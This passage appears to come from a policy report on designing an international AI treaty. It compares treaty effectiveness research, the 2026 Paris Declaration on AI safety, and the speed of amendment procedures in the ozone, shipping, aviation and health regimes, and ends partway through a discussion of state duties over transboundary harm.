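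He adds that opportunities for international agreement don't last. After the Baruch Plan failed, effective control of nuclear weapons took decades. In 1970 the American diplomat George Kennan proposed an International Environmental Agency, which governments did not create, and environmental law is still scattered across many treaties. The nuclear example is the stronger one, because a single environmental agency might have been as slow as the climate talks, and the ozone treaty worked very well without one.

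Some early rules have lasted, including the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which banned nuclear weapons in orbit and national claims to the Moon two years before anyone walked on it. Like the ban on blinding lasers, it forbids a few acts that governments had not yet come to depend on. The seabed negotiators tried something much harder, writing economic rules for an industry that did not exist. On this evidence, an early AI treaty is safer if it bans a small number of dangerous acts and avoids detailed economic rules. A ban on training runs above a modest size would not be this kind of ban, because companies already depend on such runs.

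### Statistical evidence on whether treaties work

A broader objection is that most treaties achieve little, whatever their subject. In 2022 a team led by Steven Hoffman, a professor of global health and law at York University in Toronto, published a synthesis of the statistical research in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* after ten years of work. The researchers screened 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties, as Hoffman recounts in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. His co-author Mathieu Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 of these gave enough detail for a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. Their analysis covered 53 treaties.

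The evaluations measured outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour, so the team converted the results to a common statistical scale. It then compared treaties by subject and tested whether particular features were associated with better results. The team had already listed most of these comparisons in a published plan, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, which makes it less likely that it chose them afterwards for their striking results.

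Trade and finance treaties consistently had the effects their drafters intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* cites the Kyoto Protocol as one that did worse than the trade treaties. A few treaties may have done damage. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with an increase in child labour, whereas the main trade treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, was associated with a fall. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences for breaking them.

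Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design feature associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman define enforcement as the power of a court, committee or other legal authority to impose a specific consequence, such as a financial sanction or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference, which weakens the case for copying the Paris Agreement's system of public reports. The researchers conclude that new treaties without enforcement are unlikely to be worth the effort unless they concern trade or finance.

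Other results are more useful to supporters of an AI treaty. Treaties negotiated by a handful of countries tended to do better than those with hundreds of signatories, perhaps because large groups weaken the text until everyone can accept it. Studies also found the largest effects when they measured from signing, much smaller ones from ratification, and none from entry into force. The negotiation itself may therefore change what governments do, through press attention and contact between officials, even if some never ratify.

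### How far the statistics can be trusted

The headline claim is stronger than the evidence supports. A finding of no significant effect can mean that the treaty failed or that there was too little good data to tell. Poirier and Hoffman accept that either could be true of many of the treaties they covered, and they call for better research.

The common scale may also favour trade treaties. The team used Z-statistics, which divide an estimated effect by its standard error, or how uncertain the estimate is. A treaty can therefore score well either because it had a large effect or because researchers had a lot of data. Economists have decades of trade figures for thousands of pairs of countries. Researchers who study torture or arms control have far less data, and no one can count the nuclear wars that a treaty prevented.

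Fair comparisons between a treaty's members and non-members are also hard to find. Every UN member except the United States has joined the convention on children's rights, which leaves almost no non-members to compare. When a treaty does have non-members, they usually differ from the members in other ways. Countries may join a treaty because they already intended to do what it requires, in which case the treaty did not cause their compliance.

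Political scientists had argued about this problem long before the 2022 synthesis. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting foreign payments mostly kept to it. Jana von Stein objected that the rule had merely screened out governments that were not ready to comply. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain countries. They also criticised von Stein's statistical method and found that selection explained little of the difference between the two sets of results.

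The enforcement finding has the same weakness, because governments accept penalties most readily when they expect to comply. Adding penalties to a draft treaty might therefore lose members without improving anyone's behaviour. The Kyoto Protocol had penalties, but Canada withdrew before they could apply to it.

The synthesis is still the best general evidence, and it should make drafters wary of a framework that contains only reports and meetings. It offers much more support for the ozone treaty's trade restrictions and the proposal to certify countries' AI regulators, because both put countries that stay outside at a disadvantage. It offers less support to sceptics who prefer voluntary agreements, since those usually have even less enforcement than the treaties that failed.

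### National laws that reach abroad

The sceptics' alternatives have the advantage that governments already use them. *International AI Institutions* notes that states now tend to extend existing rules and bodies instead of creating new ones, and that American policy has been moving from treaties towards non-binding agreements.

Rules in a large market can regulate companies everywhere without a treaty. A company that must meet strict rules to sell in Europe may find it cheaper to build one product that meets them and sell it worldwide. Scholars call this the Brussels effect. The EU's AI Act could work in this way, much as export controls on chips do.

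Companies can also keep a product out of the market. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its models from the EU because it considered the rules there too unpredictable. A law based on market access is weaker still against a company that trains a dangerous model abroad and uses it only internally. Other countries have no vote on the law and no assurance that the legislature that passed it won't repeal it. A treaty would give them a say in the rules and bind the other government to follow them, at least until it withdrew.

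### The Paris Declaration

Company commitments are the fastest option. Nine companies and the leaders of nine countries, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, signed Macron's Paris Call on 9 November 2026. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) is more detailed than the usual statement of principles, but nearly every promise in it has a qualification.

| Subject | Promise | Qualification |
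|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Developers support evaluation by independent experts | "Where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practice |
| Shutdown | Developers build ways to shut models down, even during training and internal use | Only for operations within their control |
| Test results | Signatories publish findings in a standard format and create a shared public repository | Only findings that are not sensitive |
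| Serious incidents | Signatories recognise the value of sharing timely information | They will explore whether a new mechanism for this would help |
| Whistleblowers | Governments offer confidential channels | For concerns about systemic risks, on reasonable grounds |

The shutdown promise is the most valuable, because it covers models that the public never sees and that a market regulator might never reach. The signatories also commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. The strength of this commitment depends on those authorities, and neither the United States, where several of the companies are based, nor China signed. Google, Meta, xAI and all Chinese developers are missing from the list of companies.

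Maas calls the record of industry codes mixed, since many have been too narrow or have attracted too few companies. The Paris text sets no deadlines and assigns nobody to check whether signatories keep their commitments. A company that spends months on testing may lose customers to one that never signed. Executives seem to know this. Amodei has called on developers to "pace the frontier" by slowing down until safety work and independent oversight catch up, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind support the idea. But they have not helped to work out the details, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* A treaty could oblige governments to impose the same delay on all their companies, so that a careful developer would not fall behind a careless one.

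### Coalitions and technical standards

Coalitions of willing governments can move faster than the UN because their members already agree on much. The finding that small negotiations produce better treaties partly supports this approach, although the synthesis did not cover informal groups. The American version is the partnership of free-market economies that Helberg described, whose members adopted a Declaration on AI Opportunity in June 2026.

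The best precedent for such a group is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries created in 1989 without a treaty. Its public list puts pressure on the countries it names because its members control most of the world's banking. A coalition on AI would need similar control over chips or cloud computing, which is difficult without the United States. If the United States led the coalition and China stayed out, the group would lack the rival whose behaviour its members most wanted to limit. Poorer countries would also have to follow rules they had no part in writing. A treaty open to every state lets them help write the rules and gives rivals the same duties.

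Technical standards are the least controversial alternative. Standards bodies bring together engineers from companies and governments, including Chinese and American ones, to agree on definitions and methods. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, describes how an organisation should manage the risks of its AI systems, and customers can ask a supplier to prove it complies. The Paris signatories want similar agreement on how to test frontier models.

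A standard can give laboratories a common way to measure a model's skill at designing pathogens, but governments have to decide how much skill is too much and whether to make anyone stop. They can give a standard legal force when they do. World Trade Organization rules already require members to base technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist and are suitable, so even this modest alternative gets some of its force from a treaty.

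## How fast treaty rules can be changed

Governments that want to change a treaty must follow the procedure it sets out, and some procedures are much faster than others. In 1990 the parties to the ozone treaty tightened their limits on CFCs in a little over eight months, while the parties to the Kyoto Protocol took eight years to bring a second round of emissions targets into force.

How fast a treaty's rules can be changed depends mostly on how the treaty treats a government that does nothing. Under the slow procedures, a change takes effect only after enough governments have formally accepted it. Most of the fast procedures treat a government as consenting unless it objects, and a few bind even a government that objects. The dates below run from the adoption of each change to its entry into force.

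| Procedure | Votes or acceptances needed | Who is bound | Real case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of the sea, amendment by conference | Half the parties to call the conference, then ratification by two thirds | Parties that ratify | None |
| Law of the sea, amendment without a conference | No objection from any party in 12 months, then ratification by two thirds | Parties that ratify | None |
| Climate convention and Kyoto Protocol, amendment | Consensus or a three-quarters vote, then acceptance by three quarters of parties | Parties that accept | Doha Amendment, December 2012 to December 2020 |
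| Climate convention, annex | Consensus or a three-quarters vote | Every party that does not object within six months | Six countries added to Annex I, December 1997 to August 1998 |
| Ozone treaty, amendment | Two-thirds vote, then a set number of ratifications | Parties that ratify | Kigali Amendment, October 2016 to January 2019 |
| Ozone treaty, adjustment | Consensus, or a two-thirds vote with majorities of both developing and developed countries | Every party | London adjustments, June 1990 to March 1991 |
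| Chemical weapons, schedules | A recommendation by the Executive Council that no party opposes, or else a decision of all the parties | Every party | Novichok nerve agents, November 2019 to June 2020 |
| Ship safety, technical annexes | Two-thirds vote in committee, then objections from no more than a third of parties | Every party that does not object | Port security rules, December 2002 to July 2004 |
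| Aviation standards | Two-thirds vote of ICAO's Council, unless most members disapprove | Every member, except where it reports a difference | Aircraft tracking, November 2015 to November 2018 |
| International Health Regulations | Majority vote of the World Health Assembly | Every party that does not reject the change within ten months | Pandemic rules, June 2024 to September 2025 |

### Why nobody has amended the law of the sea convention

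The United Nations' *Final Provisions* sets out how the Law of the Sea Convention can be amended. Article 312 has allowed parties to propose amendments since November 2004, ten years after the convention took effect. The Secretary-General circulates each proposal, and a conference meets only if at least half the parties reply in favour within 12 months. The conference must exhaust every effort at consensus before it votes, as the delegates who negotiated the convention from 1973 to 1982 did.

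Two thirds of the parties to the law of the sea convention must ratify an amendment before it takes effect. With about 170 parties, that is roughly 114 ratifications, nearly twice the 60 that brought the convention itself into force. Even then, the amendment binds only the countries that ratified it. A state that joins the convention later would normally follow the new text in its dealings with those countries and the old text with the other parties.

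Article 313 of the law of the sea convention allows amendments without a conference, but one objection within a year defeats the proposal. Amendments to the rules on deep seabed mining go through the Council and Assembly of the Seabed Authority instead. They need ratification by three quarters of the parties, and a year later they bind all parties, including those that never accepted them. The parties have agreed never to amend the principle that the seabed is the common heritage of mankind.

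No amendment has ever passed by any of these routes, partly because the thresholds are high. The convention is also a package deal, so a government that reopened the rules on straits would invite its neighbours to reopen the rules on fishing.

### Three agreements added alongside

Governments have updated the law of the sea convention by writing additional treaties, called implementing agreements. The United Nations publishes the convention and three of these agreements in one volume.

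The 1994 agreement replaced the seabed mining terms that industrial countries had refused. Negotiators could not have used Article 312, because its ten-year wait begins when the convention enters into force, which had not yet happened. The General Assembly instead adopted a separate treaty, which parties read together with the convention as a single text. Any state that has ratified the convention since then has automatically accepted the agreement. Around twenty early members of the convention never formally joined the agreement, but they take part in the Seabed Authority on the new terms.

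The 1995 agreement covers fish that move between national waters and the high seas. It needed only 30 ratifications, but getting them took more than six years. The United States joined the agreement in 1996, although it has never joined the Law of the Sea Convention. It could not have joined an amendment to the convention, because only parties can accept amendments.

The third is the 2023 High Seas Treaty, which took effect in January 2026. A UN working group first met to discuss its subject in 2006, about twenty years earlier.

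This method lets willing countries go ahead without the others' permission, and it avoids renegotiating the original treaty. It suits an AI treaty that needs to cover a new subject, such as military uses, some years after its adoption, but it is much too slow for changing a number.

### Standards written by another body

The duties in the convention can also change without a new treaty. Articles 94 and 211 require each state to hold the ships on its register to "generally accepted" international rules on safety and pollution. Most of those rules come from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), so states' duties under the convention grow as governments accept new IMO rules. The convention does not mention double hulls, for example, but the IMO has required them on new oil tankers since 1993.

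Lawyers disagree about how many countries must accept a rule before it is "generally accepted", and whether the rule then binds a country that refused to join the IMO treaty containing it. The uncertainty has done little harm, since a ship that ignores common standards will have trouble entering foreign ports.

An AI treaty could likewise require governments to hold developers to generally accepted methods of testing. Its drafters would not have to define a good test, which nobody can yet do with confidence. But whoever writes the testing standards would decide part of the treaty's content. The members of technical committees who write such standards are often engineers employed by the companies concerned, so a government might want a right to object before a new standard took effect.

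### Kyoto's eight-year amendment

If consensus fails, Article 15 of the climate convention lets three quarters of the parties present and voting adopt an amendment. The parties have agreed voting rules for few other decisions. In 2011 Mexico and Papua New Guinea proposed an amendment to introduce voting on other matters, but the parties have never voted on it.

After an amendment to the climate convention is adopted, three quarters of all the parties must accept it before it takes effect. The Kyoto Protocol has the same rule, and its Doha Amendment shows how long acceptance can take. Delegates adopted the amendment on 8 December 2012 to set emissions targets for 2013 to 2020. It needed acceptance by 144 of the protocol's 192 parties and did not reach that number until October 2020. It took effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period the targets covered.

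Fewer than 40 countries had targets under the amendment. Most of the acceptances therefore had to come from governments without targets, and few of them treated the amendment as urgent. The delay did less damage than it might have because the European Union and others had already put their targets into their own laws. Rivals in AI might be less patient, because a government that slowed its own companies while it waited for 144 acceptances would be trusting everyone else to do the same without a binding duty.

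Annexes to the climate convention change more quickly. Under Article 16, an amended annex binds every party that has not objected in writing within six months of the UN circulating it. The parties used this procedure in 1997 to add six European countries, including Croatia and Slovenia, to the list of those with heavier duties, and the change took eight months. The procedure is quick because it excludes contentious matters. Annexes may contain only lists, forms and similar technical or administrative material, and a country can be added to the list amended in 1997 only if it agrees.

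### Adjustments under the ozone treaty

An adjustment under the Montreal Protocol is more powerful, because it can change the limits themselves. The Secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. Under the text published by METI, Japan's industry ministry, two thirds of the parties present and voting can adopt the proposal if every effort at consensus fails. The decision normally takes effect six months after the UN sends out formal notice, according to a note in the International Environmental Agreements Database's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*. A party can opt out only by leaving the treaty.

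The Montreal Protocol originally gave the heaviest users of ozone-depleting chemicals extra influence. A two-thirds vote to adjust the controls had to include countries responsible for at least half of the parties' total consumption. In 1990 the parties replaced this condition, and the text published by the Ozone Secretariat now requires a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. The change gave countries with small industries a collective veto over rules that would later apply to them. An AI treaty would face the same choice between weighting votes by computing power and counting governments in groups.

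The parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted both an adjustment and an amendment at their London meeting in June 1990, so the two procedures can be compared directly. The adjustment entered into force on 7 March 1991 (Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990)). The amendment, which added new chemicals, entered into force seventeen months later, on 10 August 1992 (United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*). Later adjustments took about as long as the first. One adopted in November 1992 took ten months, and most of another, adopted in December 1995, took eight (United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996)).

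Adjustments cannot add new chemicals, so the parties had to amend the protocol to phase down HFCs. They adopted the Kigali Amendment on 15 October 2016, and it entered into force on 1 January 2019 (UK government, *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol*, 2024). Ratification did not delay this, because the amendment had passed the required 20 ratifications by November 2017, more than a year before the earliest date its text allowed (SDG Knowledge Hub, *Kigali Amendment Enters into Force Bringing Promise of Reduced Global Warming*).

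Countries were slow to ratify the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol. Madagascar became the 174th to do so in August 2026, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Madagascar joins global effort against climate change* (2026). Almost ten years after the amendment was adopted, more than twenty of the protocol's 198 parties were still not bound by it.

### Adding nerve agents to a list

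Amending the Chemical Weapons Convention itself is close to impossible, because a single negative vote at the amendment conference defeats a proposal. Technical changes, including changes to the schedules of chemicals, can follow a faster route. The OPCW's Executive Council considers a proposal within 90 days. If it recommends the change and no party objects within another 90 days, the change is approved. If a party objects, the proposal goes to the annual conference of all the parties, which can decide by a two-thirds vote. An approved change binds all parties 180 days after the OPCW announces it.

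The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention did not change its schedules of controlled chemicals for more than twenty years. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy. That October, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two groups of these agents to the schedules. Russia, which Britain blamed for the attack, proposed a list of its own. The annual conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019, and they took effect on 7 June 2020.

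Adding Novichok agents to the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention took about twenty months from first proposal to binding rule, which was quick given that Russia and the West were accusing each other of lying about the subject. But a Soviet chemist had revealed the agents' existence in the early 1990s, and governments left them off the schedules partly because they did not want to publish structures that others could copy. A quick procedure helps only once someone proposes a change, and governments might be just as reluctant to describe dangerous capabilities in an AI treaty that listed them.

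### Silence as consent at sea and in the air

Shipping governments invented tacit acceptance after the ordinary amendment procedure failed. Between 1966 and 1973, parties to the 1960 version of SOLAS, the main ship safety treaty, adopted six sets of amendments. Each needed acceptance by two thirds of the parties, and none got it, according to IMO's *Conventions*. In 1974, governments put the amendments into a new treaty, the modern SOLAS, and changed the procedure at the same time.

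Under the *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, 1974* (LexisNexis, 1974), the International Maritime Organization's safety committee adopts amendments to most of the technical annex by a two-thirds vote. An amendment counts as accepted after two years, which the committee can shorten to one, unless more than a third of the parties object, or parties whose ships make up at least half of the world's tonnage do. Amendments to the treaty's main articles and the first chapter of its annex still need active acceptance by two thirds of the parties.

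According to the IMO, amendments usually enter into force in 18 to 24 months. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments wrote an entire code on the security of ships and ports, adopted it in December 2002 and had it in force by July 2004. Governments can also choose a slower schedule. The resolution in the UK government's *Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* (2020) gave shipowners time to prepare by not counting one set of 2016 amendments as accepted until July 2019.

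Aviation has a similar procedure. ICAO's Council adopts technical standards by a two-thirds vote, and they take effect after about three months unless a majority of all member states disapproves. A country can opt out of any standard, but it must report the difference to ICAO, which informs the other members. They may then refuse to recognize its certificates.

After a Malaysian airliner disappeared with 239 people on board in March 2014, ICAO's Council took twenty months to adopt a rule that airlines must track aircraft over the oceans every 15 minutes. Airlines had three more years to comply, because many needed new equipment or contracts. Amending the Chicago Convention itself can take much longer. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, ICAO's members agreed within a year on an article against using weapons on civil aircraft in flight, but it did not take effect until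 1998.

### Health rules and the American rejection

The International Health Regulations set rules for how governments report and respond to disease outbreaks. They bind 196 parties without requiring ratification. The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the World Health Organization's members, adopts changes by majority vote, and each government may then reject a change by a deadline. After the United States proposed shortening that deadline, the Assembly cut it from 18 months to 10 in 2022.

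On 1 June 2024 the Assembly agreed by consensus on a large set of changes based on the experience of COVID-19. They include a new and higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and a promise of better access to medical products for poorer countries. American officials had helped lead the talks, but a new administration rejected all of the changes on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline, arguing that they would give the World Health Organization too much influence over American health policy. The changes took effect for most other countries that September.

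The procedure worked as intended. One government's refusal did not hold up the others, and no government was bound by a duty it had rejected in time. Rejection also did the United States very little harm, because the Regulations do not attach any loss of trade or market access to it. Governments have the same right in aviation in principle, but opting out of a serious safety standard can close foreign airports to a country's airlines, which gives a reluctant government a strong reason not to opt out.

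### A compute threshold that goes out of date

A simple calculation shows how much these delays matter for AI. Suppose a treaty requires a licence for training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the compute then needed for some worrying ability. If the amount needed halves every *h* months, and a change to the treaty takes *T* months, then by the time the new threshold applies the old one is too high by a factor of

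2^(T/h)

Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of eight months has a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. In newer research, Epoch found somewhat faster progress in a 2025 analysis of benchmark scores, but a group at MIT found that most of the measured gains appear only in large training runs, so small models have improved much more slowly. The table therefore uses the whole range.

| Time to change the rule | Comparable case | Drift if *h* = 5 | Drift if *h* = 8 | Drift if *h* = 14 |
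|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Shorter than any case above | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 8 months | Ozone adjustment of 1990 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 18 months | A quick SOLAS amendment | 12 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 27 months | Kigali Amendment | 42 | 10 | 3.8 |
| 8 years | Doha Amendment | about 600,000 | 4,096 | 116 |

On the middle estimate, a delay as long as Doha's would make the threshold meaningless, because a run that once needed nearly 30,000 H100 chips for 100 days would need only seven chips for the same 100 days. Nobody knows whether efficiency can keep improving at this rate for eight years, so the largest figures are not forecasts. If the MIT group is right, progress would slow as the runs got smaller. But even with a 116-fold improvement, a company with 250 chips could do the run.

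These figures also slightly understate the delay under the fast procedures, since they start from the day of adoption. The ozone treaty requires six months' notice of a proposal. Adding that to the eight months the 1990 change took to enter into force gives fourteen months, and a drift of 3.4 on the middle estimate. Negotiating the new figure would add further delay.

The EU already has a procedure of this kind for AI. The European Commission can change the AI Act's training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations as technology improves, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months, a period they can extend to six. No global treaty delegates so much to an executive body, but the example shows that a compute threshold needs a quick way to be updated.

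Drafters could also build the decline into the treaty, as the ozone treaty did with its phase-out schedules. The threshold might halve every eight months unless the parties decided otherwise, which would make it 64 times lower after four years. If the true halving time were five months, the threshold would then be about 12 times too high, and if it were 14 months, about six times too low. Both errors are large, but a fixed threshold would be 776 times too high in the first case and 11 times too high in the second. With a schedule, a government could also no longer keep the rule weak by blocking every decision.

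Finke expects parties to a treaty that caps training compute to raise the cap in stages as the danger falls, and warns that companies would work hard to meet whatever condition the treaty set for raising it, whether or not the danger had fallen. It may therefore be sensible to make the cap easier to lower than to raise. Governments that fear being stuck with an overly strict rule would want the cap to be easier to raise, or the rule to have an expiry date.

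### The shipping vote that never came

The IMO's attempt to price carbon shows where fast procedures stop working. In April 2025 its environment committee approved a draft Net-Zero Framework, an amendment to MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships. Ships that fell short of a clean-fuel standard would pay into a fund run by the IMO (Zaritsky and Patrick, *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?*, 2026). The fund would reward the cleanest ships and help poorer countries with the costs. American diplomats walked out and threatened "reciprocal measures" against countries that supported the plan, but 63 delegations voted for it and 16 against.

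The committee met again in October 2025 to adopt the framework formally, which needed two thirds of the votes. By then the United States had threatened supporters with visa restrictions, port fees and sanctions. The committee never voted on adoption. A proposal led by Singapore and Saudi Arabia to adjourn for a year passed by 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, according to Global Trade Review's *Momentum on landmark IMO net-zero deal “fading” after talks postponed*. Adjourning needed only a simple majority and spared hesitant governments from choosing a side. CIMAC, an association of engine makers, reports in *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net Zero Framework* that China voted for the delay, and that Japan, South Korea, Greece and Cyprus abstained after supporting the framework in April.

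Delegates were also arguing over whether tacit acceptance should apply. *IMO MEPC/ES.2 Meeting Summary* (2025), by LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's ship register, sets out the two options in the draft. Under the usual procedure, the framework would take effect unless a third of the parties, or parties with half the world's tonnage, objected. Under the alternative, two thirds of the parties, together holding half the tonnage, would have to accept it actively. The two procedures could easily produce different results because many small governments never send either an objection or an acceptance.

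By spring 2026 the IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, thought the talks were "back on track" (IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus* (2026)). The committee planned to resume the adjourned session on 4 December. But the United States still rejected any carbon tax or central fund, and in November it told other delegations that a deal without either could start in 2029 (Ship & Bunker's *US Open to 2029 Start for IMO Emissions Deal* (2026)). Several delegations raised a more basic objection, that compulsory payments fall outside the part of MARPOL that the framework would amend (Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026)). If they are right, the fast procedure cannot be used to introduce such payments.

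The session of 4 December never resumed. The committee agreed on a three-page outline of a new text. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) reports that the outline leaves the main financial questions open. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that a single emissions target would at first replace the framework's two tiers, and that shipping companies could meet it partly by investing in green projects that might earn them a profit. Tonga complained that the outline was "simply delaying the major fights til the next session".

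The new rules would take effect in 2029 instead of 2027, if governments adopt them. If an AI threshold had to halve every eight months to stay current, a two-year delay would leave it eight times too high.

Dominguez defended the decision not to force a vote. According to Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, he argued that a divided membership would have made it harder to write the detailed guidelines and set up the checks that the framework needs. He had a point. Large ship registers had joined the opposition, and Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than two fifths of the world's tonnage, so objections from the large registers might have defeated the framework within the year even if it had won the vote. However, waiting has not produced agreement either, and the governments that wanted the strongest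 rules have made most of the concessions.

Tacit acceptance shortens only the stage after adoption. It removes the years of waiting for parliaments to approve a change, which was the main problem with SOLAS and Kyoto, but it does little to stop a powerful government determined to block adoption.

### Speed and consent

The United States objects to the framework largely because it could be bound without its consent. Each of the IMO's 176 members has one vote, and Zaritsky and Patrick think the United States objects less to taxing shipping than to a tax that its Treasury neither collects nor spends. They estimate that the framework would cost each American about $15 a year by 2030. A dispute over so little money suggests that the United States would resist an AI body with similar powers even if its rules cost little.

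American courts have also had doubts about fast procedures. In 2006 a federal appeals court refused to enforce decisions by the parties to the Montreal Protocol on exemptions for methyl bromide. Those decisions were not adjustments, but the judges worried that treating them as law would let an international meeting make American law without Congress. A parliament asked to ratify an AI treaty will want to know how much later meetings can change without its approval.

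Governments have accepted quick changes most readily when the subject was narrow. Adjustments alter the size and timing of limits that every party has already accepted in principle. The IMO's framework, by contrast, would have used a procedure designed for technical rules to create a worldwide charge and a fund to spend the revenue. An AI treaty could put thresholds, lists of tested capabilities and reporting forms in an annex that parties can adjust, and put any new kind of duty in a protocol that each state must ratify. It could also limit how far a single adjustment may move a threshold, for example to a factor of ten, so that no government would fear losing a whole industry in one vote.

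The voting rule is harder to design. The ozone treaty's double majority is an attractive model, under which a change would need a majority of the countries with frontier developers and a majority of all the others. But if the first group contained only the United States and China, its majority would require both, so each would have a veto. Adding countries that make chips or host large data centres to that group would remove the vetoes, but it would also give the two countries a reason to stay out of the treaty.

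Drafters can combine procedures from several sources. Microsoft argues that it is more useful to ask which functions AI governance needs than which existing institution it should resemble. An AI treaty could combine the ozone treaty's adjustments with the opt-outs used in aviation. For a sudden danger, it could let a technical body lower a threshold immediately, with the change lapsing after six months unless the parties confirm it. Governments would then be bound without their consent for at most six months, and on the middle estimate the threshold would drift by a factor of less than two in that time.

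## How treaties handle harm that crosses borders

Even if parties keep an AI treaty's thresholds up to date, some accidents will happen, and the country harmed may have had no part in building or approving the model. The general rule for such cases comes from a dispute about a smelter and is older than any of the treaties compared so far.

### From a smelter's fumes to a general duty

In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur dioxide from a lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia, drifted into the American state of Washington and damaged crops and trees. A private company owned the smelter, but Canada agreed to take responsibility for the damage, and the two governments went to arbitration. The arbitrators awarded the United States $78,000 in 1938, on top of $350,000 that Canada had already agreed to pay. In 1941 they held that no country may permit a use of its territory that causes serious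 injury by fumes in another country, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. They also ordered the smelter to limit its emissions and monitor them.

In 1949 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) applied a similar idea to a danger other than pollution. Mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships in the Corfu Channel and killed more than 40 sailors. The court held that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships, though it did not find that Albania had laid them.

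The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, wrote down the modern rule in its 2001 *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries*. Article 3 requires a state to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant transboundary harm, or at least to minimise the risk. Harm is significant if it is more than detectable, even if it is not serious. The rule covers activities that will probably cause significant harm and also those with a small chance of causing a disaster, which is what people who worry about frontier AI mostly have in mind.

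This is a duty of due diligence, not a guarantee. *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (ITLOS, 2011) explains that it would be unreasonable to hold a state liable for every violation by people under its jurisdiction, but unsatisfactory to let it disclaim responsibility for whatever private people do.

The International Law Commission describes the care a state must take as what one would expect of a good government, and more dangerous activities require more care. A government must also keep up with changes in technology. It cannot argue that its own laws left it powerless to act, a point the Commission traces to an 1872 arbitration. During the American Civil War, Britain had failed to stop a shipyard near Liverpool from building the *Alabama*, which then raided Union shipping. Britain argued that it owed only the care governments ordinarily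 take in their domestic affairs. The arbitrators leaned towards the American definition, which required "active vigilance", and held that a neutral country with inadequate laws had to amend them.

The 2001 articles are not a treaty. The General Assembly only "took note" of them, as their special rapporteur recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Pemmaraju, 2023). Their core duty still binds states as customary law, at least for environmental harm. But the articles cover only harm that results from an activity's "physical consequences", because the Commission wanted to exclude disputes over interest rates and other economic policies. That limit is a serious obstacle to using the articles for AI.

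### Governments that sponsor private companies

The 2011 opinion by the seabed chamber of the law of the sea tribunal is the closest precedent for a state that hosts an AI company. Nauru wanted to sponsor a seabed mining company but feared it could not pay for an accident, so the Seabed Authority asked the chamber what a sponsoring state owes.

The judges answered that a state that sponsors a company must "deploy adequate means" and "do the utmost" to make the company obey the rules. The state must have laws and enforce them, since a contract with the company is not enough. It must also apply a precautionary approach and require an environmental impact assessment. The judges held poor sponsors to the same standard of supervision as rich ones, because otherwise companies would seek out "sponsoring States of convenience".

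ITLOS was much more lenient with governments on payment. The company pays for the damage it wrongfully causes. A sponsoring government that neglected its duties pays only if the victim proves that the neglect caused the damage. If the government met its duties and the company goes bankrupt, nobody has to pay for the remaining damage. The judges suggested that the Authority create a trust fund to fill this gap, and the Authority's unfinished mining regulations would include one.

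### Warnings before and after an accident

The Law of the Sea Convention applies the general rule to pollution. Article 192 requires states to protect the marine environment, and Article 194 requires them to ensure that activities under their control do not damage other states by pollution. If a state has reasonable grounds to expect substantial pollution from a planned activity, Article 206 requires it to assess the effects as far as practicable and share the results. Under Article 198, a state that learns of actual or imminent damage must immediately notify the states likely to be affected.

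Governments wrote the main treaty on accident warnings, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. Two days later, workers at a Swedish power station more than 1,000 kilometres away set off radiation alarms, and Moscow admitted the accident that evening. States adopted the convention in September, and it took effect in October because it needed only three states to accept it. They could move so quickly partly because the convention does not deal with blame or compensation and makes notice of accidents with nuclear weapons voluntary.

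| Rule | What triggers a warning | Who warns whom | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
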